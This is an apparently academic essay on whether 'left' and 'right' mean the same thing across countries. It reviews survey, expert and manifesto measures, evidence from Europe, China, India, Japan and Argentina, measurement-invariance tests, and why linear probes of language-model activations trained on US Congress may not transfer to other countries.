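"Left–right" can refer to the labels people give themselves and their parties, or to a set of policy positions that tend to go together, such as support for higher taxes, legal abortion and more immigration. It can also refer to a dimension that a statistical method recovers from votes or texts, which researchers then name based on who falls at each end. The three nearly coincide among American politicians today but can differ elsewhere, so it matters which one a researcher has measured.

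Surveys measure how people label themselves on a left-right scale, which usually runs from 0 to 10 or from 1 to 10. The answer doesn't show whether someone who picks 7 was thinking of taxes, religion or loyalty to a party.

Expert surveys ask political scientists to score the parties of a country they know well. The leading one in Europe, the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, began in 1999 with 14 Western European countries and later expanded eastwards. It asks for a general left–right score from 0 to 10 and has separate questions on particular issues. It also distinguishes an economic axis from a cultural one called GAL–TAN, which runs from green, alternative and libertarian parties to traditional, authoritarian and nationalist ones. Boratyn, Brzyski and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning and Statistical Approaches to Measuring Similarity of Political Parties*, point out that experts can draw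 on everything they know about a party but usually aren't told which positions correspond to which points on the scale. The general score therefore mixes the left or right label with the bundle of policy positions, and each expert decides how much weight to give each.

Manifestos offer a more mechanical measure. Coders for the Manifesto Project, the largest collection of this kind, assign each statement in a party's programme to a category. The project's standard index counts 13 categories as right-wing and 13 as left-wing:

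index = 100 × (R − L) / N

Here R and L are the numbers of right-wing and left-wing statements, and N is the total number of statements. The categories are the same in every country, so the index assumes that the positions within each one go together and can't test whether they do. A party that writes equally often about expanding welfare and defending traditional morality scores near zero, as a centrist party would. *Methodology (manifesto analysis)* describes how to avoid this problem by coding two axes separately. One is GAL–TAN, and the other runs from state intervention to free markets and covers topics such as privatisation, taxation and welfare. Boratyn and colleagues report that expert surveys mostly agree with other measures of party position, but that manifesto data diverge, possibly because of how researchers convert them into scores.

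DW-NOMINATE, which uses roll-call votes to place legislators on a statistical dimension, works well as a measure of ideology partly because American legislators have some freedom to vote against their leaders. In most parliaments, governing parties vote together to keep the government in office, and the opposition votes against them. Hix and Noury (2016), in *Government-Opposition or Left-Right?*, analysed votes in 16 legislatures and found that in most institutional settings this divide explained voting better than the parties' policy positions did. If a researcher applied DW-NOMINATE to such a parliament, the first dimension would largely measure who was in power rather than ideology.

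### The case for a common axis

The Italian philosopher Norberto Bobbio made the best-known argument that left and right have a stable meaning. In *Left and Right*, he defines them by their attitudes to equality. The left regards most inequalities as social and wants to reduce them, while the right regards more of them as natural or useful and is more willing to accept them. Bobbio treats liberty as a separate question, which divides moderates from extremists on both sides. His definition applies wherever people disagree about inequality.

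The definition's generality is also a weakness, because equality can mean equality between income groups, castes, religions, the sexes or nations, and a party may favour one kind and oppose another. A researcher can use the definition to classify a demand, but people who make one egalitarian demand may not make the others.

Jost and colleagues (2003) try to fill this gap with a theory from psychology. In *Political Conservatism as Motivated Social Cognition*, they argue that the two core components of conservatism, resistance to change and acceptance of inequality, meet the same psychological needs to reduce uncertainty and manage threat. People with strong needs for security should therefore defend both traditional morals, which offer a familiar way of life, and the existing economic hierarchy, which offers a familiar social order. The paper's meta-analysis combined 88 samples from 12 countries.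 If the theory is right, the economic and cultural halves of the American left-right axis are linked for psychological reasons that are mostly not specific to the United States.

The broadest early evidence comes from Huber and Inglehart's *Expert Interpretations of Party Space and Party Locations in 42 Societies* (1995), which used questionnaires completed in 1993 by 343 political scientists who specialized in party systems. Huber and Inglehart asked whether people in each country spoke of left and right, which issues defined the distinction, and whether there was a second, independent line of conflict. They concluded that a left–right dimension could be found in most political systems, but that its connotations depended on a society's political and economic conditions.

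Both sides of the debate can cite this result, because it supports the claim that most countries have something called left and right but doesn't show that a single scale would fit them all. The respondents, about eight per country, were political scientists, who learn to describe party systems in these terms.

### Economic and cultural views in 99 countries

If the bundle has a psychological basis, people with right-wing cultural views should usually have right-wing economic views as well. The largest test of this is *Are Cultural and Economic Conservatism Positively Correlated?* (Malka, Lelkes and Soto, 2017), which used 229 national samples from the World Values Survey, covering 99 countries and 325,802 people between 1989 and 2014. The cultural measures were attitudes to sexual morality (abortion and homosexuality), immigration and women's place in the workforce. The economic measures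 were attitudes to social welfare and to private or state ownership of business. Malka and colleagues computed the correlation within each country for all six pairs of one cultural and one economic attitude.

| Cultural and economic attitude | Average correlation, post-communist countries | Average correlation, other countries | Countries with a significant positive correlation | Countries with a significant negative correlation |
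|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual morality, social welfare | −0.088 | −0.004 | 15.3% | 37.8% |
| Sexual morality, business ownership | −0.078 | −0.001 | 20.8% | 35.4% |
| Immigration, social welfare | −0.109 | −0.018 | 11.1% | 46.9% |
| Immigration, business ownership | −0.118 | −0.031 | 7.4% | 58.0% |
| Women's role, social welfare | −0.030 | −0.007 | 12.2% | 36.7% |
| Women's role, business ownership | −0.043 | −0.015 | 8.2% | 34.0% |

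For every pair, negative correlations outnumbered positive ones. Malka and colleagues call the negative pattern "protection–freedom". People at one end want the state to protect both their traditions and their livelihoods, while people at the other want it to interfere with neither. In the surveys that measured it, a strong need for security was associated with right-wing cultural views but left-wing economic ones. Higher income and more education were associated with left-wing cultural views and right-wing economic ones. These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that the same set of needs produces both cultural and economic conservatism.

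The correlations are very small, though. With about 3,300 respondents per country on average, a correlation of 0.035 is enough for statistical significance. Suppose that economic and cultural scores have equal variance and a correlation of ρ. An axis that adds the two scores, like the American one, then captures this share of the total variation:

(1 + ρ) / 2

An axis that subtracts one from the other, like protection–freedom, captures (1 − ρ) / 2 of the variance. For sexual morality and welfare in post-communist countries, ρ is −0.088, so the shares are 46% for the sum and 54% for the difference. Survey error probably weakens the measured correlation, since the two welfare questions correlate at only 0.22 with each other and the two sexual morality questions at 0.41. The standard correction for unreliable measures would roughly double ρ to −0.19 and move the shares to 40% and 60%. Even then,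 neither axis would summarise most people's views well. A later review, *How different are cultural and economic ideology?* (2020), describes the two dimensions as often moderately and sometimes strongly correlated, with a size and direction that vary between individuals and countries.

The exceptions, which fit the American case, were people in developed countries with a strong interest in politics. Among them, the relationship was flat or slightly positive. Malka and colleagues suggest that such people hear from politicians and the media which positions belong together, and adjust their own. This agrees with the older view in political science that parties group positions together and attentive voters learn the grouping from them.

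The study is stronger evidence about ordinary people than about politicians. Applying a probe trained on Congress to the posts of an average voter, whether in Romania or Ohio, assumes a structure that most voters don't have. Applying it to party leaders is a separate question, because parties may be more alike across countries than their voters are.

### Which issues make a party left-wing?

Benoit and Laver, in *Party policy in modern democracies*, took up this question with expert surveys in 47 democracies, including the new ones in Eastern Europe. Their experts placed each party on a general left–right scale and on specific policies, which makes it possible to ask how the specific positions predict the general one. With two policies, the relationship is

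LRₚ = a + b₁Eₚ + b₂Cₚ

where LRₚ is the general score of party p, Eₚ is its position on the economy, and Cₚ is its position on social questions such as abortion. If left and right meant the same thing everywhere, b₁ and b₂ would be the same in every country. They aren't, although the variation has limits. Malka and colleagues, citing this work, conclude that the axis differs somewhat between developed countries but describes broad economic and cultural positions fairly consistently.

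Even within the West, "left" and "right" are somewhat loose labels. Cochrane, in *The Contours of Left-Right Disagreement in Western European and Anglo-American Democracies*, used Benoit and Laver's data on 21 countries and found that party positions on redistribution, immigration and social liberalism went together among parties of the left but not among parties of the right. The label "right-wing" therefore conveys less about a party's policies than "left-wing" does. The meaning of the labels also changes over time. Lachat, in *Two dimensions in one?*, notes that new issues and challenger parties have made cultural conflict more prominent in Western democracies and economic conflict relatively less so.

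Economic and cultural positions coincide so closely among members of the two parties in Congress that a probe trained on them could predict DW-NOMINATE equally well with almost any weights b₁ and b₂. The choice of weights matters only when the probe is applied to a party whose economic and cultural positions differ. For example, on a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right), a party might stand at −0.6 on the economy and +0.6 on culture. If the probe gives the economy a weight of 0.8 and culture 0.2, the party scores −0.36 and looks left-wing. Swapping the weights raises its score to +0.36, which looks right-wing. More data from the same Congress would do little to settle which weights the probe has learned.

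### Left and right after communism

Parties of this kind were common in post-communist Europe, where the link between people's values and their left–right position is also weakest. In *Basic Personal Values and the Meaning of Left-Right Political Orientations*, Piurko, Schwartz and Davidov (2011) tested whether people's basic values predicted where they placed themselves on the left–right scale. They used representative samples from 20 countries in the 2002–2003 European Social Survey and divided the countries into liberal, traditional and post-communist groups. In the liberal and traditional groups, people on the left cared more about universalism (concern for the welfare of everyone) and benevolence (care for those close to them), while people on the right cared more about conformity and tradition. In the post-communist group, values explained little of where people placed themselves.

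*Basic values, ideological self-placement, and voting* (2017) found that the main value contrast behind left-right self-placement across 16 countries was between universalism and security (the preservation of social order). But the relationship between values and self-placement was weak in Poland and close to zero in Ukraine and Slovakia.

Aspelund, Lindeman and Verkasalo (2013), in *Political Conservatism and Left–Right Orientation in 28 Eastern and Western European Countries*, tested how the two components of conservatism proposed by Jost and colleagues, resistance to change and acceptance of inequality, relate to left–right orientation. They used two rounds of the European Social Survey, with 46,103 and 50,601 respondents. Both components were associated with a right-wing orientation in the 15 Western countries, but the direction of the association varied in the 13 former communist countries.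 According to a London School of Economics summary of the research, acceptance of inequality predicted a right-wing orientation in 10 Western countries in 2006 and 12 in 2008, but had little or no relationship with it in most of Central and Eastern Europe.

One explanation is that the established order under communism was economically egalitarian. Someone who dislikes change might therefore miss state jobs and stable prices, and place themselves on the left for the same reason that an American of similar temperament votes Republican. Malka and colleagues give a similar explanation for why the protection–freedom pattern is so common in these countries. According to the LSE summary, differences in political and economic development are another possible explanation, but they can't explain the results for several countries, such as Estonia.

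The parties show a related pattern. In Western Europe, they tend to line up from left-wing and GAL to right-wing and TAN. Vachudova and Hooghe (2009) describe a different line in post-communist Europe, running from the economically hard-left and hard-TAN position associated with communist parties to parties that favoured both free markets and cultural openness. They argue that the European Union strengthened the latter end through its leverage over countries that wanted to join.

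This line is rotated about 90 degrees from the Western one. Suppose a country's two main rival parties are at (−0.6, +0.6) and (+0.6, −0.6), where the first number is economic position and the second is cultural position. A scale that weights the two equally would give both parties a score of 0, so it would not distinguish the parties that disagree most.

Countries within the region differ too. Rovny (2020) reviews research that groups together the Czech Republic, Poland, Hungary and Slovenia, where quick market reforms led parties to compete over economic policy. Estonia and Latvia also built market economies, but ethnic divisions there could override economic ones. A Latvian party's position may therefore depend more on whether its voters speak Latvian or Russian than on its tax policy.

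#### When left-wing governments cut spending

In *When Left Is Right*, Tavits and Letki (2009) made the strongest claim about post-communist Europe, that the usual pattern was reversed and left-wing parties spent less than right-wing ones. They argued that left-wing parties, many of them successors to communist parties, wanted to prove that they accepted the market and had broken with the past. These parties also had loyal supporters, whom they could persuade that cuts were a last resort. Right-wing parties had to spend more to relieve the hardship that reform had caused. Tavits and Letki illustrated the argument with Hungary and Poland, then tested it on total, health and education spending in 13 countries from 1989 to 2004 and found the reversal they had predicted.

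Later work has narrowed the claim. Beckmann, Schweickert and colleagues, in *Drivers of Government Activity in European Countries* (2020), objected that the evidence for it came from the years before these countries joined the European Union, lacked a Western comparison group and left out regulation. Their analysis covered 25 EU countries from 1990 to 2014. They found a reversal only in specific cases, most likely in government spending in Eastern countries with liberal market economies. Estonia has such an economy, and its left-wing parties are clearly pro-market. In Slovenia, which has a more coordinated economy, left-wing parties with roots in the old regime defended state intervention.

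*Partisan Fiscal Policy*, a working paper on eight countries from 2001 to 2017, found the conventional pattern, in which conservative governments reduced spending and improved the budget balance by 0.4% to 0.7% of GDP. They cut health care and social security but increased subsidies.

The reversal was therefore probably a feature of the transition, and even then it didn't extend to every economic policy. Beckmann and colleagues cite evidence that right-wing governments privatised more than left-wing ones, as in the West, especially in the early years. In the 1990s, the same left-wing party could take a right-wing position on budgets and a left-wing one on privatisation. More recently, Poland's firmly traditionalist Law and Justice party increased both regulation and public spending, including through a large child benefit programme. "Left" and "right" therefore have no single fixed post-communist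 meaning.

Political texts provide similar but less clear evidence. In *Multilingual Power and Ideology Identification in the Parliament*, Çöltekin, Kopp and colleagues (2024) collected speeches from 28 European parliaments and labelled each as left or right according to Wikipedia's classification of the speaker's party. They left out centrist parties and those that Wikipedia placed outside the scale, such as "big tent" or single-issue parties. They then trained a separate simple classifier for each parliament on short sequences of characters. Guessing would score about 50. The classifiers scored 83.6 in Turkey, 75.5 in Sweden and 74.9 in Britain, but only 45.4 in Poland and 40.7 in Slovenia. The average was 48.5 across the 11 post-communist parliaments and 62.1 across the other 17.

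This could be because left and right are less distinct in post-communist politics, but there are other possible explanations. The classifier was untuned, and the data were often lopsided, with left-wing speeches making up only 11% of the Polish training set. France also scored only 45.0 despite having a political left and right, so a low score doesn't show that the distinction is absent.

### China, India, Japan and Argentina

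Most of the research on party positions comes from Europe, so other regions are a harder test. Malka and colleagues chart countries in order of how closely cultural and economic views follow the left–right pattern, starting with the most positive correlation.

| Country | Sexual morality and business ownership (rank among 96) | Women's role and social welfare (rank among 98) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 7 | 6 |
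| Argentina | 11 | 41 |
| India | 26 | 78 |
| South Korea | 61 | 7 |
| Japan | 74 | 62 |
| China | 78 | 66 |

The United States is close to the top on both lists. India and South Korea rank very differently depending on the questions used, which suggests that whether a country "has" the American bundle is too crude a question. The underlying correlations are small, so modest differences can move a country many places. The rankings also omit issues that the World Values Survey items don't cover, which are the most important ones in several of these countries.

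Pan and Xu (2018), in *China's Ideological Spectrum*, analysed a large online survey in China with 50 statements about politics, economics and culture. Individual opinions were only weakly correlated, and no single dimension could describe them adequately. But the dimensions were highly correlated with each other. People who preferred authoritarian rule were more likely to support nationalism, state intervention in the economy and traditional values, while those who preferred democratic institutions were more likely to support market reforms.

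Chinese political opinion therefore has something like an axis, but it groups issues differently from the American one. In Chinese debate, "left" commonly refers to the side that defends socialism and a strong state, and "right" to the side that wants markets and political liberalisation. A Chinese leftist may therefore agree with American Democrats about state intervention and with American Republicans about tradition. The sample is also a limitation, because people who chose to take a political quiz online were hardly typical of the population.

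**India.** In *Ideology and Identity*, Chhibber and Verma (2018) argue that Indian politics is ideological, contrary to the common view that it runs on patronage and personalities. Using national election surveys and other data, they identify two lines of conflict. The politics of statism concerns how far the state should direct society, including whether it should regulate social customs and redistribute property. The politics of recognition concerns whether the state should make special provision for disadvantaged castes and protect religious minorities. They attribute much of the rise of the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), the Hindu nationalist party that has governed since 2014, to its success in uniting people who oppose both statism and recognition.

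Each conflict partly resembles an American debate. Statism includes disagreement over the size of government, and recognition includes disagreement over affirmative action. But disputes about whether the state should reform marriage customs or temple practices have no close equivalent in Congress. Bobbio's definition doesn't solve this problem, since a party can support equality between castes and still oppose redistribution between rich and poor. A single American score would merge the two conflicts and might reflect only the secularism of the BJP's opponents or only their economic positions.

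In Japan, the closest words to "right" and "left" for most of the period since 1945 have been *hoshu* (conservative) and *kakushin* (progressive). The two camps disagreed mainly about the constitution's renunciation of war and the alliance with the United States, and less about economic policy. The conservative Liberal Democratic Party introduced universal health insurance in 1961 and spent heavily on rural areas. A probe trained on American politics that relies on attitudes to welfare would therefore miss the issue that best separated the Japanese parties.

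The labels also mean different things to different generations. Jou and Endo (2016), in *Generational Gap in Japanese Politics*, found that older voters put the Communist Party at the progressive end of the scale. Younger voters tended to put the Japan Restoration Party there instead, a party that combined market reforms with a hawkish foreign policy. They seem to have understood "progressive" as "in favour of reform". If that is right, even a probe trained on Japanese self-placements would learn a mixture of two meanings.

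**Argentina.** Argentine voters understand left and right, but the main political divide cuts across them. The Peronist movement, founded by Juan Perón in the 1940s, has included politicians from both sides. The government privatised the oil company YPF in the 1990s under the Peronist president Carlos Menem, then took back control of it in 2012 under another Peronist, Cristina Fernández de Kirchner. The political scientist Pierre Ostiguy describes a second axis, from "high" to "low" politics. High politicians are formal, polished and attached to institutions, while low ones are plain-spoken, local and personal. Peronists are mostly low and their opponents mostly high, and each camp has its own left and right. An American probe might place Menem and Fernández de Kirchner correctly on economic policy without capturing that they came from the same party and appealed to many of the same voters.

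### The word "liberal"

Translation adds another problem because "liberal" means different things in different countries. DW-NOMINATE runs from liberal to conservative, and in the United States "liberal" means left of centre. In much of Europe, it suggests free markets and individual rights. Germany's Free Democrats, for example, call themselves liberal and want lower taxes. Australia's Liberal Party is the main party of the centre right, and Japan's Liberal Democrats are the country's conservatives. In China, liberals are on the right, which is consistent with Pan and Xu's results.

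A researcher who translates "liberal politician" into German therefore changes the concept along with the language. If a probe scores the German prompt as more right-wing than the English one, it may be working correctly. "Left" and "right" are safer to translate, but as the Japanese case shows, they don't always have the obvious equivalents.

### Missing axis, different bundle or different midpoint

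An American scale can fit another country badly for three reasons. The country may have the same axis with a different midpoint, which is like the shift described earlier for German activations, and a correct offset would fix it. Its axis may instead bundle different issues, which is like the rotation, and no offset can fix that. Or the country may have no axis that organises its politics, in which case there is nothing for the American direction to match.

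| Place | Best-supported explanation | What an American scale would get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | Broadly the same axis, with looser links between issues on the right | Possibly the midpoint, and parties that mix left-wing economics with traditional culture |
| Post-communist Europe during the transition | A different bundle for many parties | The opposition between left-TAN and right-GAL parties |
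| Ukraine and Slovakia | A label with little connection to basic values | What voters mean when they place themselves |
| Estonia and Latvia | An ethnic divide that can override the economic one | Parties that compete for different language groups |
| China | A different bundle | The pairing of state intervention with nationalism and tradition |
| India | Two different axes | The difference between statism and recognition |
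| Japan | An axis with a different main issue, and labels that vary by generation | Constitutional and security policy |
| Argentina | The same axis, with a stronger one across it | Peronism |

The least common finding is that a country's politics has no structure at all. Huber and Inglehart's experts located a left–right dimension in most countries, and where it is weak, researchers have usually found some other line of conflict. The near-zero results for Ukraine and Slovakia concern only the values behind people's left–right self-placement, so parties there could still disagree in consistent ways that voters' use of "left" and "right" doesn't capture.

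The evidence for a shared axis with a different midpoint is best for economic policy in Europe. LSE's *Mapping Europe's party systems* (2015) describes a way to check whether a party that scored 5 in Sweden would also count as centrist in Britain or Poland. In their 2010 survey, the Chapel Hill researchers gave experts in every country the same short descriptions of three imaginary parties. If Swedish experts gave the middle party a 4 and Polish experts gave it a 6, researchers could use the difference to adjust the scores of real parties. Bakker and colleagues analyzed the same survey in *Anchoring the experts* (2014) and found limited evidence that experts in different countries understood the economic scale differently. That supports comparing European parties on economics, but the finding doesn't extend to cultural issues or to countries outside the survey.

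The political centre can differ greatly between countries even if experts everywhere use the left-right scale in the same way. The supplement to the study by Malka and colleagues lists average attitudes to abortion and homosexuality on a scale from 0 (most permissive) to 1 (most traditional). The average was 0.944 in Algeria in 2002 and 0.271 in Andorra in 2005. Someone who scored 0.6 would have been unusually permissive in Algeria and rather traditional in Andorra. Whether that person counts as left-wing or right-wing depends on whether they are compared with their compatriots or with the world, and a probe trained on Congress measures everyone against American legislators.

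## When a score means the same thing in two countries

Survey researchers faced cases like the Algerian and the Andorran long before anyone built a probe. For a fair comparison, a score must measure the same thing in the same way in each group, a condition they call measurement equivalence or measurement invariance. Their tests for it distinguish the three problems an American scale can have abroad: a missing axis, a different bundle of issues and a different midpoint.

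### From an opinion to an answer

Nobody can observe an opinion directly, so the tests start from a model of how an opinion becomes an answer. Weber (2011), in *Testing for measurement equivalence of individuals’ left-right orientation*, writes it as

R = τ + λO + ξ

Here R is the answer a person gives, O is the opinion behind it and ξ is random error. The loading λ is how many points the answer rises when the opinion moves one point to the right. The intercept τ is the expected answer of someone whose opinion is at zero. A questionnaire with several questions has one equation per question, all with the same O.

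Suppose Danes and Czechs hold the same opinions, but the Czech translation of a question sounds milder, so Czechs answer one point higher, which makes the Czech intercept one point higher. A researcher who compares the two averages will wrongly conclude that Czechs are further to the right, but one who compares how strongly income affects the answers in each country will get the right result. If the Czech loading is twice the Danish one, the income comparison fails too, because any effect of income on opinion will look twice as large in the Czech data.

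| Level | What must be the same in both countries | What researchers may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The structure: the same questions reflect the same dimension | Only whether the dimension exists |
| Metric | The structure and the loadings | How the score relates to other variables, such as income |
| Scalar | The structure, the loadings and the intercepts | Averages |

A failure at the configural level is the most serious. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method*, a study of a depression questionnaire, explains that the groups then differ either in what the questions measure or in which questions measure it, so their scores cannot be compared at all.

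### Two tests in Europe

Weber tested the left–right question in the 2008–2009 European Social Survey, in which respondents place themselves on a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right). At least 20 minutes later, some respondents, chosen at random, answered the same question again, while others answered a version with the ends labelled "extreme left" and "extreme right". Weber assumed that the extreme labels mark the same two points for everyone, and used that version as the standard for judging the ordinary one.

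A single equation, with an intercept of −0.31 and a loading of 1.06, described the answers in 22 countries and West Germany, so the question reached the scalar level there. East Germany, Finland and France needed an intercept of −1.31 and a loading of 1.28. Someone whose opinion is 8 would answer about 8.2 in most countries but 8.9 in those three. At an opinion of 5, the gap is 0.1. Most people place themselves near the middle, so correcting for the difference hardly changed the country averages.

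Weber tested how people use the numbers from 0 to 10, not what they mean by left and right. Sweden and Poland both passed the test, but the same paper shows that what people mean can still differ widely between them. Weber also estimated how self-placement depends on whether people think the government should reduce income differences, a question with five answers from strong agreement to strong disagreement. Each step towards disagreement moved Swedes 0.95 points to the right and Poles 0.01 points to the left. Between the two ends of the question, that is a difference of almost four points in Sweden and practically none in Poland.

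The test also cannot detect whether "extreme right" means something different in Ukraine, because both versions of the question would shift together and the equation would stay the same. It also covers only people who answered, and 43% of Ukrainian respondents did not place themselves on the scale, compared with 1% in Britain.

*Bringing values back in* (2008) examined the European Social Survey's scale for basic values such as tradition and universalism. The scale reached the metric level across 20 countries, but the scalar level only within some subsets of them. Researchers can therefore compare how closely traditional values go with a right-wing position in each country, which is the kind of comparison behind the weak results for values in post-communist Europe. They can compare how traditional two countries are only if both are in the same subset.

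### Whether the tests ask too much

Scales often fail tests of scalar invariance, and researchers disagree about how much this matters. One response is to relax the standard. *Testing for Approximate Measurement Invariance of Human Values* requires loadings and intercepts to be approximately equal instead of identical, and applies this looser test to the values scale using data from 274,447 respondents in 15 countries.

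Welzel and Inglehart (2015), in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*, reject the standard itself. They question whether a measure is valid only if its items go together, and whether patterns among individuals take priority over patterns among countries. Using a scale of emancipative values as their example, they argue that a construct's items can be entirely unrelated among individuals while its country averages are still strongly linked to other features of those countries. On this view, researchers should judge a measure mainly by such external links.

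A later debate was about whether value scales are reflective or formative measures. In a reflective measure, a hidden cause produces all the answers, as a fever raises the reading on every thermometer, so the answers should correlate. In a formative measure, the items together make up the concept, as income and education make up social status, and they needn't correlate. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021), in *Non-invariance?*, treat value scales as formative and failures of equivalence as an overstated problem. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that the formative reading lacks sufficient theoretical support, and use two examples to show that ignoring failures of equivalence can substantially distort conclusions.

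Neither reading of left and right justifies using an American scale in other countries. If ideology is a hidden cause of people's views on both taxes and abortion, the near-zero correlations that Malka and colleagues found in most countries suggest that this cause is weak or absent there. If left–right is only a sum of positions, as in the formative view, those correlations are not a problem, but the positions still have to be weighted, and this view gives no reason to take the weights from Congress.

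Probe researchers already use a criterion close to Welzel and Inglehart's when they correlate a probe's scores with expert ratings. It tests usefulness well, but it is a poor test of whether a score means the same thing in two places, because the score can predict well in each for a different reason.

### The three levels applied to a probe

The levels apply to probes by analogy. If a probe trained on Congress were applied to Polish parties, the configural level would require one dimension to order positions on the same issues in both countries, so that opposing abortion and favouring lower taxes fall on the same side in Poland as in the United States. At the metric level, a given change of position on abortion would move the score by the same amount in both countries. At the scalar level, a score of 0 would mark the same position in both. An auditor whose probe reached only the metric level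 could say which of two answers about Polish politics is further to the right, and by how much, but not whether either is to the right of a centre shared by the two countries.

The analogy fails in one important respect, because a probe's input is a vector of activations and not a set of answers to questions. A survey researcher estimates a separate loading for each question in each country and may find that the loadings differ. A probe has a single list of weights, which the researcher learns from American data and applies everywhere, so the fact that the weights are identical across countries is not evidence of equivalence. Any difference between countries enters earlier, when the language model turns, for example, a Polish text into activations. To obtain something like a loading, a researcher has to vary one issue in a text and record how far the score moves. For example, the researcher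 could rewrite one passage of a party programme so that it supports legal abortion instead of opposing it.

Failures are also harder to interpret with probes than with surveys. A survey records Poles' own answers, whereas a probe measures how one model represents Poland. An odd result could reflect Polish politics or a model trained on little text about Poland.

### Weights that the training data cannot settle

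Even before it leaves the United States, a probe may have no well-determined weights to compare, because economic and cultural positions coincide so closely in Congress. Suppose that it can read two things from the activations, a politician's economic position E and cultural position C, both from −1 (left) to +1 (right), and that it predicts the score

ŷ = w₁E + w₂C

If every lawmaker's economic and cultural positions are exactly equal, the label equals both. The prediction is then (w₁ + w₂)E, where E is the shared position, so any two weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly. Different pairs of weights give different predictions only when the two positions differ, as they do for a party that is economically left (−0.8) and culturally traditional (+0.8).

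| Weight on economy | Weight on culture | Error on lawmakers | Score of the party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | +0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Cross-validation cannot choose between these probes, since the lawmakers in the test half have the same correlation as those in the training half.

All three pairs of weights give the same squared error, so ridge regression selects the pair with the smallest penalty, λ(w₁² + w₂²), where λ is now the strength of the penalty and not a loading. The penalty is λ for the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) but only λ/2 for (0.5, 0.5). For any fixed sum, equal weights have the smallest sum of squares, so ridge splits the weight evenly for a reason that has nothing to do with politics. As a result, a party with strong views on both subjects looks centrist.

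A few lawmakers whose economic and cultural positions differ would break the tie, though perhaps not by enough. Suppose the label depends only on economics, so that the right weights are (1, 0) and the party belongs at −0.8. If both positions have an average of zero and the same variance, ridge regression gives the party

score = −0.8 × D / (D + λ), where D = ½ Σᵢ (Eᵢ − Cᵢ)²

D measures how far the two positions diverge across the training set. For 276 lawmakers, a variance of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.95, D is about 2.8. The party then scores −0.59 when λ is 1 and −0.17 when λ is 10, although the label contains no cultural information at all. (These values of λ aren't comparable with the λ = 1 that Kim and colleagues used, because the effect of the penalty depends on the units of the activations.)

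An even split also assumes that the model represents both positions equally strongly. If cultural differences are twice as large in activation space as economic ones, a probe can produce the same change in its score with a smaller weight on culture, so the penalty on large weights makes it rely more on culture. With E and C tied, the effective weights become 0.2 for economics and 0.8 for culture, and the party scores +0.48. A centrist score is therefore the default, but the actual score depends on how a particular head arranges its activations, which can't be inferred from the probe's accuracy on Congress.

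### From transfer to sameness of concept

If a probe trained on Congress ranks another country's parties well, it is tempting to conclude that left and right mean the same thing there. The argument runs as follows:

1. The probe puts the other country's parties in nearly the same order as that country's experts do.
2. It can do this only if the activations for those parties vary along the probe's direction roughly in step with the experts' scores.
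3. If one direction tracks the left–right label in both countries, the label measures the same thing in both.
4. Therefore left and right mean the same thing in both.

The first premise can be tested by measurement, and the second follows from the definition of a linear probe. The argument fails at the third premise, because tracking a label only requires correlating with it, and a mixture can correlate with each of its components.

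Imagine two countries in which economic and cultural positions are unrelated. In the first, experts use "left" and "right" purely for economics, and parties differ twice as much on economics as on culture, measured by standard deviation. In the second, the labels are purely cultural and parties differ twice as much on culture. A probe with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 has the same correlation with the experts' scores in both countries:

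r = 1 / √(1 + 0.5²) ≈ 0.89

That is higher than the best single head achieved on Congress itself. But tracking a country's labels does not show that they mean the same thing as the American ones. One country's labels are about economics and the other's are about culture, so they cannot both match the American meaning.

A better test would compare weights as well as rankings. For each country, a researcher could use Benoit and Laver's data to estimate the weights behind the experts' general left–right score, then estimate the weights behind the probe's score. In the first imaginary country, the experts' weights would be 1 and 0 and the probe's 0.5 and 0.5, so the test would reveal the mismatch despite the high correlation. The test needs enough parties whose economic and cultural positions diverge, so post-communist Europe would suit it better than Congress.

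A correlation doesn't establish even the weaker claim that the *model* has one concept of left and right. If the model did have one, that still wouldn't show what Poles mean by the words, since the model's concept could be the American one. A probe's failure in another language doesn't show that the concept differs either, because a rotation between languages can also make a probe fail.

Successful transfer does support the narrower claim that the probe gives a usable ranking of parties in that country, at least for parties like those in the test. In practice, this is often sufficient.

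### Four axes instead of one

The most direct way to avoid choosing weights is to predict each dimension separately instead of a single score. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained separate probes for four dimensions based on 8values, an online political quiz. They took 970 headlines from AllSides, an American site that rates the political slant of news outlets, and had GPT-4o write about 10,000 statements about them from the left and right of each dimension. The probes were logistic regressions, with the same kind of penalty as ridge regression, trained on the activations of eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

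| Dimension | Left | Right | Topics include | Best accuracy, Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | Equality | Market | Jobs, taxes, banking | 98.7% |
| Diplomatic | Globe | Nation | Immigration, foreign policy | 99.1% |
| Civil | Liberty | Authority | Guns, abortion, free speech | 91.6% |
| Society | Progress | Tradition | Religion, education, LGBTQ issues | 96.5% |

Probes like these give the party at −0.8 and +0.8 one score for economics and another for tradition, so nobody has to decide how to combine them. Separate probes also seem to be more accurate on unfamiliar text. For comparison, Hu and colleagues trained a single left–right probe, which did fairly well on held-out statements of the same kind but was less accurate on new material. The four separate probes stayed accurate. However, some of the new material came from the 8values questionnaire, which gave the separate probes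 an advantage because they were trained on definitions from the same scheme.

Hu and colleagues also compared directions in Llama3-8B, taking each one from the main axis of variation in the activations instead of from a trained probe. The similarity between the directions for economic equality and civil authority was 0.85 at layer 8 and −0.17 by layer 28. They treat the early overlap as a confusion of left with right that later layers resolve. Vocabulary may explain some of the overlap, because their appendix gives "regulation" as an example term for both equality and authority. Pairing equality with authority is a confusion by American standards, but it is close to what "left" commonly means in China.

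The training statements may not be as separate as the four labels suggest. GPT-4o was told to pretend to be a left-leaning or right-leaning assistant that especially supports a concept such as equality. A statement about taxes could therefore contain other signs that the speaker is generally left-wing, and the design includes no statements that deliberately combine left-wing economics with traditional morality. A much stronger test would be to write such mixed statements and check that their moral content doesn't affect the economic probe's score.

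The scheme puts liberty on the left, but in American debates over guns it's usually conservatives who appeal to liberty. This may be one reason the civil probe was the least accurate of the four in all eight models.

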